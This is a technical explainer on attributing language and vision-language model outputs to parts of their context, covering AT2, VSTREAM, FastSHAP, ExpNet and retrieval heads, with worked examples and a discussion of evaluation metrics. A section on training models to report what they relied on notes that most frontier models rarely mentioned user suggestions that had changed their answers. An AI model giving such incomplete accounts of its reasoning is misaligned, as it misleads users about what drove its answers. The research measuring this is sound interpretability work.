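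The sampling also determines what the scores estimate. Every subset of the tokens is equally likely, so if the scores were unrestricted, the ones that correlate best with the logits of one answer would be the tokens' Banzhaf values, times some constant. But AT2's scores must come from weighting the heads, with the same weights for all 2,000 examples. They therefore only approximate Banzhaf values, and a token that matters only when most of the context is present may get a low score.

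### A worked example with two heads

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and a context has three sources. For one answer, head A gives the sources attention of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The rest of each head's attention goes to the question and other tokens outside the sources. With all the sources, the answer's logit is 3, a probability of 0.95. Removing source 1 lowers the logit to −1, a probability of 0.27, while removing source 2 or source 3 barely changes it.

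Average attention gives the sources scores of 0.35, 0.1 and 0.4. It ranks source 3 first, although removing that source has the smallest effect. Head A alone gives scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, so it ranks source 1 first. The table shows the sums of the scores for each ablation.

| Sources kept | Measured logit | Sum of scores, A and B averaged | Sum of scores, A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
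| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Correlation with the logit | | 0.48 | 0.99 |

The averaged scores are most wrong in the last row, where they predict the lowest logit of the four but the measured logit is almost as high as with the full context. Head B causes this error. Its attention alone has a correlation of −0.25 with the logits.

Training on this example would start at a correlation of 0.48 and raise head A's coefficient relative to head B's, eventually making B's negative. The highest correlation, 0.996, comes from giving B a coefficient of about −0.09 for every 1 given to A. This puts source 3's score slightly below source 2's, which matches the order of their measured effects. AT2 allows negative coefficients, so it can count a head's attention against a source, which no average of attention weights can do.

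The example is simpler than real training. AT2 hides a random half of the sources in each ablation, rather than one source, and fits the coefficients to many answers. With 1,024 coefficients and 32 ablations, it could fit a single answer almost perfectly by chance. Head A gets a large coefficient only if its attention also predicts the outcomes for many other answers.

### What "calibrated" means for these scores

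Kang and colleagues call the importance scores that their predictor assigns to image regions "calibrated". In forecasting, predictions are calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Similarly, removing a source with a calibrated attribution score of 4 would lower the logit by about 4. Neither AT2 nor the method of Kang and colleagues produces such scores. Their coefficients are calibrated only in the weaker sense that training has fitted them to ablation effects, up to an unknown scale.

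The reason lies in the loss. For any positive number a and any number b,

correlation(a × p + b, g) = correlation(p, g)

so stretching or shifting all the predictions leaves the loss unchanged. In the example, head A could have a coefficient of 1, giving scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, or a coefficient of 100, giving 60, 10 and 10. Both have a correlation of 0.99 with the logits, and neither 0.6 nor 60 is the drop of 4 that removing source 1 causes. The data therefore cannot determine the overall size of the coefficients, which depends on their starting values and the settings of the optimiser.

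Kang and colleagues also show how this loss relates to ordinary regression. If one first rescales the logits to have a variance of 1, and then stretches and shifts the predictions to fit them as well as possible, the remaining mean squared error is

1 − correlation²

This is about 0.02 for head A and about 0.77 for the average of the two heads. The loss is therefore lower when the predictions would be more accurate after the best possible rescaling, but training does not find that rescaling.

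A score of zero still means that removing the source should make no difference, and a source with twice the score of another should have twice the effect. The zero point is not arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score would make the predictions rise with the number of sources kept.

These ratios can be far off even when the correlation is high. In the example, the best rescaling of head A's predictions multiplies them by about 7.1. The predicted effects of removing the three sources are then 4.3, 0.7 and 0.7, compared with measured effects of 4, 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted effect for source 3 is seven times the measured one. The correlation is still 0.99 because source 1 accounts for most of the variation and its predicted effect is close to the measured one.

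Another consequence is that scores from different answers aren't comparable. Suppose the two heads attend in the same way for a second answer, but the logits are 3, 2.96, 2.998 and 2.999. Removing source 1 now lowers the probability only from 0.953 to 0.951, perhaps because the model knew the fact from pre-training. The effects are all a hundredth of their earlier size, but their pattern is the same, so head A's scores again have a correlation of 0.99 with the logits. A reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which answer depended on the context and which hardly needed it.

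The scores from ContextCite, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, do contain this information, because each coefficient estimates the effect, in logits, of removing part of the context. A low top score, as for the answer about Robert Askin's party, therefore suggests that no single sentence mattered much. It would be much weaker evidence if it came from AT2. Heads may attend differently when a model ignores its context, and AT2's scores may reflect this to some degree, but AT2 isn't trained to make them do so.

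The scores therefore suit tasks that need only a ranking within one answer, such as choosing which five passages to keep. A rule such as "flag any answer whose top score is below 0.1" is unreliable unless someone has checked that threshold against ablations. To find the size of an effect for a particular answer, one can remove the top-scored source and measure the drop, which takes one extra forward pass.

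### Where the large coefficients are

Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the coefficients that AT2 learned for three models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the coefficients largest in magnitude are concentrated in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they are spread more evenly across the layers.

The Phi-3.5-mini pattern agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that middle-layer heads favour sentences labelled as evidence. Kang and colleagues also say that layers 11 to 20 contribute most to attribution in their image models. But results from the other two models show that this is not a general rule, and keeping only the middle layers to save memory might lose useful heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

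The comparison between Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B is fair because both sets of coefficients come from the same training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the summarisation, information-extraction and question-answering examples that include a context from Dolly 15k, a collection of instructions. The DeepSeek model has a different architecture, and its coefficients come from AGIEval, a set of exam-style problems in English, law, logic and mathematics. Its sources also included the model's own reasoning. Any of these differences could have affected where its large coefficients lie.

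The contrast between Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B may also help explain why average attention did so much worse on Phi-3.5-mini. If the useful heads are concentrated in a few layers, an average over all layers includes many heads that add only noise, whereas equal weights may be closer to the best ones if the useful heads are spread out. This is a guess from two models, and the plots alone can't confirm it.

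### What a large coefficient means

In the football example, the head with the highest coefficient attends to tokens that seem clearly relevant to the sentence about the three field goals, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attends to tokens that seem unrelated. AT2 learned these coefficients from Dolly 15k, a different dataset from the one containing the football report, so the result isn't just a fit to this example. However, the comparison covers only two heads and one answer, and relevance was judged by eye.

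The high-coefficient head might be bringing the three distances into the answer. A rough argument for this reading goes a step beyond one that Kang and colleagues make. Suppose that the target's logit rose in proportion to the head's output along some direction u. A token with attention weight aᵢ and value vector vᵢ would then add aᵢ × (vᵢ · u) to the logit. The best single coefficient for the head would be a typical value of vᵢ · u, which is how much a unit of that head's attention usually adds to the logit.

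Kang and colleagues caution that later layers transform a head's output further, and that linearity is an assumption to test. Even if it held, the coefficients would be hard to interpret because the heads' attention patterns overlap. They show that if the expected effect is a linear function of the features, the coefficients with the highest correlation satisfy

θ ∝ Σ⁻¹ c

where c lists the covariance of each head's feature with the effects, and Σ is the matrix of covariances among the features themselves. Because the formula inverts Σ, each head's coefficient depends on which other heads are in the fit.

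Suppose heads C and D always attend to the same tokens in the same proportions. Any two coefficients with the same sum then give the same predictions, such as 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. (Σ has no inverse here, so the formula doesn't give a unique answer.) Since AT2 starts from equal coefficients, it would adjust the two equally, and each would end up with half of what either would get alone. Ten heads that track the same useful tokens could therefore have modest coefficients even though their attention is very informative, while a single head with an unusual pattern could have a larger one. The even spread in Llama-3.1-8B might mean that many heads provide separate information or that many provide the same information.

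The size of a coefficient also depends on how much attention the head gives to the sources overall. Suppose one head gives the important source 0.4 and the others 0.02, while a second head, which puts most of its attention on the first token, gives them 0.02 and 0.001. Both heads rank the sources identically, but the second needs a coefficient twenty times larger to make the same difference to the scores. Multiplying each coefficient by how much the head's feature usually varies allows a fairer comparison. In the worked example, head B has a negative coefficient because the source it attends to most matters least, which does not imply that B makes the answer less likely.

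The training data don't show what any individual head contributes, because every ablation hides tokens from all the heads at once and leaves every head running. If a head attended to the right sentence each time but later layers didn't use its output, AT2 would still give it a large coefficient, because its attention predicts which tokens matter. Another head could be essential for putting the answer together but attend mainly to the question or to earlier words of the response. Its coefficient might then be close to zero, because its attention to the sources would be a poor guide to which tokens matter.

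A large coefficient is therefore evidence that a head's attention helps predict the effects of removing sources, given the attention of all other heads. Testing whether the model depends on the head would require switching off the head's output and measuring the target's probability again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not run that test, but their coefficients would be a reasonable way to choose which heads to test first.

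## Other learned predictors, their training targets and their inputs

AT2 learns to predict the effects of ablation from each head's attention to a source. Other learned predictors often train on ablations but don't use attention, or use attention but train on people's judgements of which words or passages are relevant. The training target determines what a high score means, so two predictors with similar inputs can measure different things.

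### VSTREAM

The method most similar to AT2 is VSTREAM, which Kang and colleagues developed for models that take an image and write a long chain of reasoning about it. These models represent the image as a sequence of vision tokens, each covering a small patch. One patch may show only part of an edge, so VSTREAM first groups the tokens into regions. It runs DINOv3, a separate vision model, to get a list of features for each patch. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the most similar groups of patches until the remaining groups differ by more than a set threshold.

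This typically gives 16 to 128 regions, such as an object, a block of text or a chart legend. The regions can be quite small. DINOv3 receives a 224 by 224 pixel image as 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Document images had a median of 68 regions, or about three patches per region.

The attribution target is one step of the reasoning, usually a sentence. For each training example, VSTREAM hides 32 random sets of regions by attention masking and measures the drop in the target's log-probability. It then fits one coefficient per head with the same correlation loss as AT2. The feature of a region R for head h in layer l is

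Mₗₕ(R) = (1 / (|Y| × |R|)) × Σⱼ Σᵢ aₗₕ(i, j), summed over the tokens j of the target and the tokens i of the region

where |R| is the number of vision tokens in the region. Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't divide by the size of the source, so AT2 uses the total attention to a source and VSTREAM uses the mean per token.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.01 to each of the 40 tokens in a chart's background and 0.05 to each of the 4 tokens in a label. If this head has a positive coefficient and the other heads are ignored, AT2's formula ranks the background first because its total weight is higher (0.4 versus 0.2), while VSTREAM's ranks the label first because its mean weight is higher (0.05 versus 0.01).

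Taking the mean attention over a region's tokens stops large regions with little attention per token from scoring highly because of their size. But an ablation hides the whole region, and a head's output is a sum over tokens. Kang and colleagues use that sum to explain why attention should predict ablation effects, which is a reason to use the region's total attention instead.

Using the mean also makes the prediction depend on where the region boundaries lie. If the clustering split the background into two equal halves, each half would still have a mean of 0.01, so together they would count twice as much as the undivided background. With totals, each half would get 0.2 and the sum would stay at 0.4. This is why AT2 can learn from single tokens and then score sentences, whereas VSTREAM's coefficients are best suited to regions like those in its training data.

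The main text of the VSTREAM paper marks each kept region with +1 and each removed region with −1, and multiplies the regions' scores by these signs before adding them up. Kang and colleagues say that this captures a contrast that marks of 1 and 0 would miss. With their loss, however, the two are equivalent. If bₖ is 1 for a kept region and 0 for a removed one, the signed mark is 2bₖ − 1, and

Σ (2bₖ − 1) × score(k) = 2 × Σ bₖ × score(k) − Σ score(k)

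The last sum is the same for every ablation of an example, and shifts and positive scaling don't change the correlation. The paper's appendix uses 1 and 0 instead, which therefore gives the same correlation.

The direction of the target matters because keeping an important region makes the drop in log-probability smaller. If the scores of the kept regions had to correlate with the drop, as the formulas in the main text imply, important regions would get the lowest scores. A reimplementation can avoid this by either using the log-probability itself as the target or adding up the scores of the removed regions.

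Kang and colleagues also tested whether a linear formula is too simple by replacing it with neural networks with hidden layers of 64, 128 and 256 units. The share of variation in ablation effects explained rose only from 0.65 to 0.67, although the largest network had about 295,000 parameters and the linear formula had 1,152. The parameter counts match a single hidden layer, so the test covers wider networks more than deeper ones. If the networks scored each region separately, as the linear formula does, they couldn't represent two regions that substitute for each other. The result suggests that a region's averaged attention contains little information that the linear formula misses, but it doesn't show that the effects of different regions add up.

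To draw a heat map, VSTREAM divides each region's score among its patches in proportion to DINOv3's attention. The variation within each region therefore comes from DINOv3, and only the regions' scores are evidence about the model under study.

### Explainers trained on Shapley values

Training a predictor on ablations predates AT2 and doesn't require attention. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate network to explain a classifier. This network takes the same input as the classifier and estimates a Shapley value for every input feature in one pass.

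It would be very expensive to compute exact Shapley values for a whole training set, and FastSHAP avoids this with a regression. A least-squares fit with equal weights gives Banzhaf values, but it gives Shapley values if the coefficients must add up to the whole effect and each subset of k out of d features has a weight proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. FastSHAP draws random subsets S with these probabilities and trains the explainer to minimise

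( U(S) − U(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) )², with the sum over the features i in S

U(S) is the classifier's output given only the features in S, U(∅) is its output given none, and φᵢ(x) is the explainer's value for feature i of input x. Each training step needs only some inputs and a few random subsets of their features. Jethani and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently flexible explainer minimises this loss and its values add up correctly, it outputs the exact Shapley values.

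FastSHAP divides any shortfall equally among the features so that their values add up to the whole effect. If the values for four features sum to 0.8 and the whole effect is 1.0, each feature gets another 0.05. This gives the scores a meaningful scale, which AT2's correlation loss does not provide.

Otherwise the two methods are closely related. Both fit the outcomes of random ablations without first computing scores for any training example. They differ in how they sample the ablations, in the loss, and in the predictor's input.

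Kernel SHAP fits a new regression for each prediction. On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, it needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Most classifiers can't accept an input with features missing, so by default FastSHAP trains another network to approximate the classifier's output when features are hidden. Any errors in that approximation carry over into the explanations.

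Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a simpler procedure in *Stochastic Amortization*. They compute a rough estimate of the attribution scores for each training example and train a network to predict these estimates by ordinary regression. This works even when the individual estimates are poor, provided they are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average to zero for each example.

To see why, let a be the true score of a source, let the label be a plus a random error, and let f be the network's prediction. Averaged over the random errors,

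average of (f − label)² = (f − a)² + average of error²

The cross term disappears because the errors average to zero. The last term doesn't depend on the network's prediction, so the prediction that best fits the noisy labels is also the true score. Suppose the true score is 2 and the label is either 0 or 4, with equal probability. Predicting 2 gives an average squared error of 4, while predicting 1 or 3 gives 5, so 2 is the best prediction even though no label equals it. If the labels were 1 or 5 instead, the best prediction would be 3, and more labels of this kind wouldn't correct the error.

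Noise in the labels still slows training. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues derive an upper bound on the remaining error that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training steps and rises with the variance of the labels. Training also requires enough examples that the network can't memorise the errors in their labels.

Covert and colleagues estimate Banzhaf values by taking the difference between the average sampled outcomes with and without the source, which gives an unbiased estimate. The scores from ContextCite's regression would be less suitable as training targets because the LASSO penalty pulls them towards zero, so a network trained on them would learn to underestimate.

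Either method would be harder to apply to a language model than to a classifier. The explainer would have to process the whole context and the response, and might need to be a large language model itself. FastSHAP's explainer also outputs a fixed number of values, one for each combination of feature and class, whereas contexts have different numbers of sources and any sentence of the response can be the target.

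Attention features avoid both problems, since every source has one number per head and the model has already processed the text. But they require access to the model's attention weights, while FastSHAP requires only query access.

### ExpNet and human labels

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) introduces ExpNet, a small network whose inputs are much like AT2's. It uses the attention weights of BERT, an older language model that Mihaila trains as a classifier. BERT places a special token before the text and classifies the text from that token's final state. For each word piece, ExpNet takes the attention between the special token and the word piece, in both directions, from each of the 12 heads in the last layer. It passes these 24 numbers through a hidden layer of 16 units to produce a score between 0 and 1.

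The labels, however, come from annotators. For HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts, people marked the words that justified the classification. For film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the words in the training data, and people marked those in the test data. The test measures agreement with these human labels. Ablation is used only in baselines such as LIME and SHAP, which alter the input to estimate each word's importance.

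Mihaila defends this choice by arguing that removing words produces unnatural text, and that a network can compensate for a missing word through another route. These are real difficulties with ablation, but human labels don't solve them, because the labels depend on the text and its correct class, not on what the model did. Suppose two classifiers both label a post as hateful, one because of an insult and the other because the post names an ethnic group. ExpNet's training labels would be the same for both. If people marked only the insult, a method that correctly identified the group's name as the second classifier's reason would be penalized.

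On HateXplain, ExpNet scored 0.473 on F1, a measure that combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that are marked. The best of the 13 other methods scored 0.396. ExpNet had trained only on the other two tasks, so its score shows that attention contains information about which words people consider important. The result doesn't show that ExpNet is better at identifying what BERT used. The other methods had to mark a fixed number of words in every post, while ExpNet could mark more or fewer, which may explain part of its advantage.

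### Choosing heads by relevance

A simpler way to learn from attention is to select a few heads and ignore the rest. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced *retrieval heads*, which locate information in a long context. The test hides a short sentence, the "needle", among irrelevant passages and asks a question that the needle answers. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight is on that token in the needle when the model writes the same token. The head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies seven tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.7.

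This rule misses heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead score each head by how much attention it gives from the question to the passages that annotators labelled as relevant:

score(h) = (1 / |q|) × Σ Σ aₕ(i, j), summed over the tokens j of the question and the tokens i of the relevant passages

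The score is averaged over a set of questions, and 70 were enough. The rule doesn't require the model to write an answer, so the score can't depend on whether the model used the passage.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two rules shared only 8 of their top 32 heads. Zhang and colleagues switched off each rule's top 32 heads separately. The model failed the needle test almost completely without the query-focused heads, and did much less badly without the original retrieval heads. This test gives direct evidence that the model depends on the query-focused heads, which a large AT2 coefficient does not.

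One method ranks passages by averaging the attention of the best 16 heads and subtracting the score each passage gets when the question is replaced by "N/A". This removes attention that a passage would get regardless of the question. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations, the top ten passages included 91.8 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3 per cent for a similar method that uses all heads. Tang and colleagues found almost no benefit from selecting heads, so the benefit seems to depend on the selection rule and the task.

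Later systems change the model itself. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model so that the attention of 16 selected heads ranks relevant passages above irrelevant ones. *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) has a model write out its reasoning, then measures attention from that reasoning instead of from the question. Its input is almost identical to AT2's, but its training target is still relevance. After such training, the attention patterns can be used to rank passages, but they no longer show how the original model used its context.

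| Method | Where the attention comes from | What determines the weight of each head |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | The target, to each source | Effects of ablation |
| VSTREAM | The target, averaged over each region | Effects of ablation |
| ExpNet | BERT's special token and each word piece, both ways | Words marked by annotators |
| Query-focused heads | The question, to each passage | Attention to passages labelled relevant |
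| RE3RANK | Generated reasoning, to each passage | Attention to passages labelled relevant |

Relevance and ablation can favour different heads when the model learned the answer in pre-training. For example, the context might contain a passage saying that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969 and a style note saying that years should have the suffix "AD". Asked for the year of the landing, the model writes "1969 AD". Removing the passage lowers the answer's logit by only 0.02, because the model can produce the year without it. Removing the style note lowers the logit by 3, because the model would then probably leave out the suffix.

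Suppose head P gives 0.5 of its attention to the passage and 0.05 to the note, while head N gives 0.05 to the passage and 0.4 to the note. An annotator would label the passage as relevant, so selecting heads by relevance favours P. If the two effects are additive, P's attention correlates with the logits over the four possible contexts at only 0.11, and N's at 0.99, so selecting heads by ablation labels favours N.

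AT2 can still get such a case wrong, because it uses the same coefficients for every answer. If P's attention predicts the effects of ablation in most training examples, P will get a large coefficient, and the Apollo passage may then score highly even though the model didn't need it. Relevance and use probably differ less on LongMemEval than on the questions about Wikipedia articles in Li and colleagues' training data, because a model can hardly know the contents of a user's past conversations.

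### Training a model to report what it relied on

The language model itself can also be the predictor. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train models to end each answer with a line that names the information the answer depended on, or reads "none". The information might be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.

To label each piece of information, they remove it and sample four new answers. They call the piece influential if the original answer agrees with it and at most one of the new answers does. They call it non-influential if the original answer disagrees with it or at least three of the new answers agree with it. They discard the remaining cases. They then replace only the final line of the original response with the correct statement and fine-tune the model on the result.

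Because the model writes new answers, the test avoids the problem in the "He is 34 years old" example, where the response's fixed text revealed the missing fact. But labels based on four samples are coarse. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, the suggestion has a 5 in 16 chance of being labeled influential, the same chance of being labeled non-influential, and a 6 in 16 chance of being excluded. Removing one piece at a time also has the weakness of leave-one-out values when two passages each suffice for the same answer. The experiments avoid this case by using either a single piece or several that support conflicting answers.

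Zhou and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential pieces that a model names and the share of non-influential pieces that it leaves out. Guessing gives 0.50. Without this training, eleven frontier models scored at most 0.66 on user suggestions. Most rarely mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini named as influential 71 per cent of the suggestions that were and 65 per cent of those that weren't. Training raised the scores of four smaller open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 on the main test set. Training on shuffled labels left the score at chance, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

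A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it already achieves 0.76 to 0.89, so these scores should be compared with that baseline. The rule does well because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But it gives the user no new information, and it performs at chance when all the answers agree with the suggestion. The trained models could still distinguish influential suggestions from the rest in those cases, which is better evidence that they had learned something about dependence. However, they made many errors. Qwen3-8B, for example, was wrong in 339 of 2,121 responses across six types of information, mostly because it mistook agreement with a piece of information for dependence on it.

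## How closely the predictions match the effects of removal

Researchers can check a predictor trained on ablations by taking answers that were not in its training data, hiding parts of their contexts, and comparing the measured probabilities of the answers with the predicted ones. In their developers' tests of this kind, AT2 and VSTREAM both did about as well as methods that need many more runs of the model.

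### AT2's results on text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets. For CNN DailyMail, the model summarizes a news article in up to three sentences. For HotpotQA, it answers questions that require facts from two of several passages. Natural Questions pairs Google queries with Wikipedia articles of up to 20,000 characters, and MS MARCO pairs Bing queries with passages from web pages. They took examples from validation data, which they had not used to train AT2, and treated every sentence of the model's response as a separate target. They scored single tokens in one set of tests and whole sentences in another.

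They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Here the targets were sentences of the final answer, and the sources were parts of the reasoning and any context. The questions came from DROP, which includes the football example, and from Global Opinions QA, which asks, for instance, how far a country should restrict gun ownership. They left out responses that did not reach an answer within 4,096 tokens.

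The first of three baselines was average attention. The second took the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to each token's input vector and scored the token by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The third was a surrogate fitted separately for each answer, as in ContextCite, using 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this surrogate "an oracle of sorts" for AT2, because with enough ablations it would give the best additive scores for that answer.

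The paper presents each method's LDS and top-5 drop only in charts, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the gaps. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It did about as well as surrogates fitted to a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini. The same ordering held for the reasoning model. Training the coefficients on general data gave similar results to training them on the task in question.

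It may seem odd that AT2 can match a surrogate fitted to the very answer in question. Part of the reason is that the surrogate's scores are noisy. Suppose 6 tokens out of 1,000 each raise the logit by w, and the rest do nothing. A simple estimate of a token's effect is the mean logit over the ablations that keep it, minus the mean over those that hide it. With n ablations, the standard error of this estimate for an irrelevant token is about

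w × √(6 / n)

or 0.43w for 32 ablations and 0.15w for 256. Among a thousand irrelevant tokens, the largest estimate will typically be 3.2 standard errors above zero. That is 1.4w with 32 ablations, so some irrelevant tokens will outrank the real ones by chance, and 0.5w with 256. LASSO copes with noise better than this simple estimate does, but it has the same 32 measurements to work from. AT2 learns from about 64,000 ablations, so chance affects its coefficients much less. Its errors come mainly from whatever the attention weights leave out.

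One of the paper's randomly chosen examples may show this noise. Phi-3.5-mini was asked which magazine stopped publication first, *Right On!* or *Castle of Frankenstein*, and it answered *Right On!*. AT2 highlighted only the beginning of the passage about that magazine. Even with 256 ablations, the surrogate highlighted dozens of fragments, many about unrelated magazines, including one about railroads.

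Matching the surrogate is therefore a weaker result for tokens than it seems, because the surrogate's scores may be much worse than the best additive scores. The comparison is more demanding when the sources are sentences, because there are far fewer unknowns to estimate.

### Shortening the context in HotpotQA

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to remove passages that a model didn't need. Most of the passages supplied with a HotpotQA question are distractors, and models answer substantially better when they get only the two relevant ones. For each of 4,000 validation questions, the researchers scored whole passages, kept the k highest-scoring ones, had the model answer again from those alone, and compared its short final answer with the correct one.

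Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations. This version of AT2 was trained on other HotpotQA questions, so the result doesn't show how well AT2 works on unfamiliar tasks.

Answer quality after pruning is also an imperfect measure of attribution accuracy. If a model answers wrongly because it relied on a distractor, an accurate method ranks the distractor first and pruning keeps it. AT2 may have benefited from being less exact in such cases. Its coefficients reflect which attention heads tracked the influential passages across 2,000 training questions, and those passages were presumably the relevant ones for most questions. AT2 might therefore give a relevant passage a high score even when the model had overlooked it, which would improve the pruned context but misidentify what the model used for its first answer.Looking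 separately at questions the model first got wrong would help show how often this happens.

### VSTREAM's results on images

Kang and colleagues tested VSTREAM on four vision-language models and five kinds of task: mathematics, science, documents, general photographs, and writing code to reproduce a chart or web page. For each model, they trained one set of coefficients on 400 examples of each kind of task and tested it on another 1,000 of each.

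They compared VSTREAM with random scores, average attention, and three methods that need more computation. InputGrad uses the gradient with respect to the image's pixels. TAM multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. AttnLRP works backwards through the network from the output, dividing the credit at each operation among its inputs. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four models' averages.

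| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 |
| InputGrad | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 |
| TAM | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 |
| VSTREAM | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 |
| Direct ablation (mean of all models) | 0.72 | 1.02 |

A top-5 drop of 1.00 means that hiding the five highest-scored regions cuts the probability of a reasoning step to about 37 per cent of its original value. Hiding the five regions with the highest average attention cuts it only to about 73 per cent.

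VSTREAM is clearly better than average attention, but on LDS it is level with AttnLRP. Apart from rounding, the two differ by at most 0.01 in either direction on each model. The paper's own results vary by more than that, with VSTREAM's LDS for documents on Qwen3-VL at 0.74 in the main comparison and 0.70 in a separate comparison of image encoders. VSTREAM's lead over AttnLRP in top-5 drop is more convincing, at 0.11 to 0.14. TAM comes within 0.07 of VSTREAM on every model. VSTREAM's main advantage over both methods is speed.

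The learned coefficients may not explain all of VSTREAM's improvement over average attention. Kang and colleagues' baseline adds up the attention on a region's tokens, whereas VSTREAM uses the mean, so the two also treat large regions differently. The comparison is cleaner for AT2, because its training starts from average attention and changes only the coefficients.

A method can perform as well as AttnLRP and still not match the effects of removal. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If the network multiplies the first two inputs first, AttnLRP's rule gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

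You and colleagues also tested BERT on film reviews. CP-LRP, an older variant that passes no credit through the attention weights, matched leave-one-out effects better than AttnLRP did. But AttnLRP did better on tests that remove or restore words cumulatively in order of importance, so which method looks better can depend on the removal test used.

The comparison with direct ablation, which hides parts of the image and measures the result, is more informative. Direct ablation scored only 0.02 higher than VSTREAM on both measures in the paper's overall averages. Its LDS is well below 1, probably because it hides one region at a time, and those effects don't add up exactly when half the image is missing. This means 0.72 isn't an upper limit. A per-example surrogate fitted to random ablations is trained to predict exactly what the LDS measures and might do better, but Kang and colleagues didn't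 include one.

For individual regions, VSTREAM's predictions explain 65 per cent of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.65), so the typical remaining error is about 0.59 (√0.35) times the standard deviation of the effects. The predictions are accurate enough to find the main regions but not to reliably rank regions with similar effects.

These results may apply only to successful reasoning. The stated procedure removes examples with wrong answers before splitting the rest into training and test sets, and Kang and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate when the reasoning went wrong.

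The two main measures can also diverge. When Kang and colleagues trained separate coefficients for each kind of task on Qwen3-VL, the LDS on the same kind of task was 0.70 to 0.74, about the same as with mixed training, but the top-5 drop was lower, at 0.78 to 0.86 compared with 0.91 to 1.09. A predictor can apparently rank random ablations just as well while being worse at picking out the five most important regions.

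### Why random scores have an LDS of 0.3

Random scores probably reach 0.3 because they are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of regions kept, which itself helps to predict the outcome. When each region stays with probability 1/2, the correlation between the sum and the number of regions kept is

mean(s) / √mean(s²)

where s stands for the regions' scores. For scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean is 1/2 and the mean square is 1/3, so the correlation is about 0.87. Random scores are therefore close to a simple count of the regions.

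Giving every region the same score amounts to counting regions. This would yield an LDS of roughly 0.35 (0.30 divided by 0.87), if the rank correlation is treated as an ordinary one. Average attention, at 0.40 or 0.41, is only slightly better. VSTREAM's LDS is about twice that of counting.

The LDS of random scores depends on how many sources matter. If k of d regions have equal, additive effects and the others have none, the correlation between the count and the outcome is √(k/d). A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 6 regions in 50. If 6 tokens mattered in a text of 1,000 tokens, the correlation would be 0.08, and random scores would have an LDS of about 0.07. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be a modest result for image regions and a good one for tokens, so comparing the scores of AT2 and VSTREAM directly is misleading.

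The main text of the VSTREAM paper describes the LDS as a correlation "across regions". Random scores would then have an average LDS of zero, but the paper reports 0.3 for them, which suggests that Kang and colleagues computed the LDS over random ablations, as the standard definition requires. Drawing the random scores uniformly from −1 to 1 would have lowered their LDS to about zero, because positive and negative scores would cancel out.

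### Whether the tests are circular

AT2 and VSTREAM learn from ablations that hide a random half of the sources by attention masking. The LDS then measures how well they predict the effects of more ablations of the same kind. An obvious objection is that they score well only because their training matches the evaluation.

The predictor's success was not guaranteed, so the objection is wrong if it means that it was. The predictor has to score the sources for new answers without using any ablations of those sources. Attention weights might have contained too little information for that, or the useful heads might have varied between answers. In either case, the learned coefficients would have predicted little better than equal ones.

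In comparisons between methods, the LDS favours AT2 and the per-example surrogate, because they are fitted to random ablations while gradients and average attention aren't. The top-5 drop favours them less, because it removes only five sources from an otherwise complete context. When there are dozens of sources or more, that is very different from hiding half of them, as the random ablations do.

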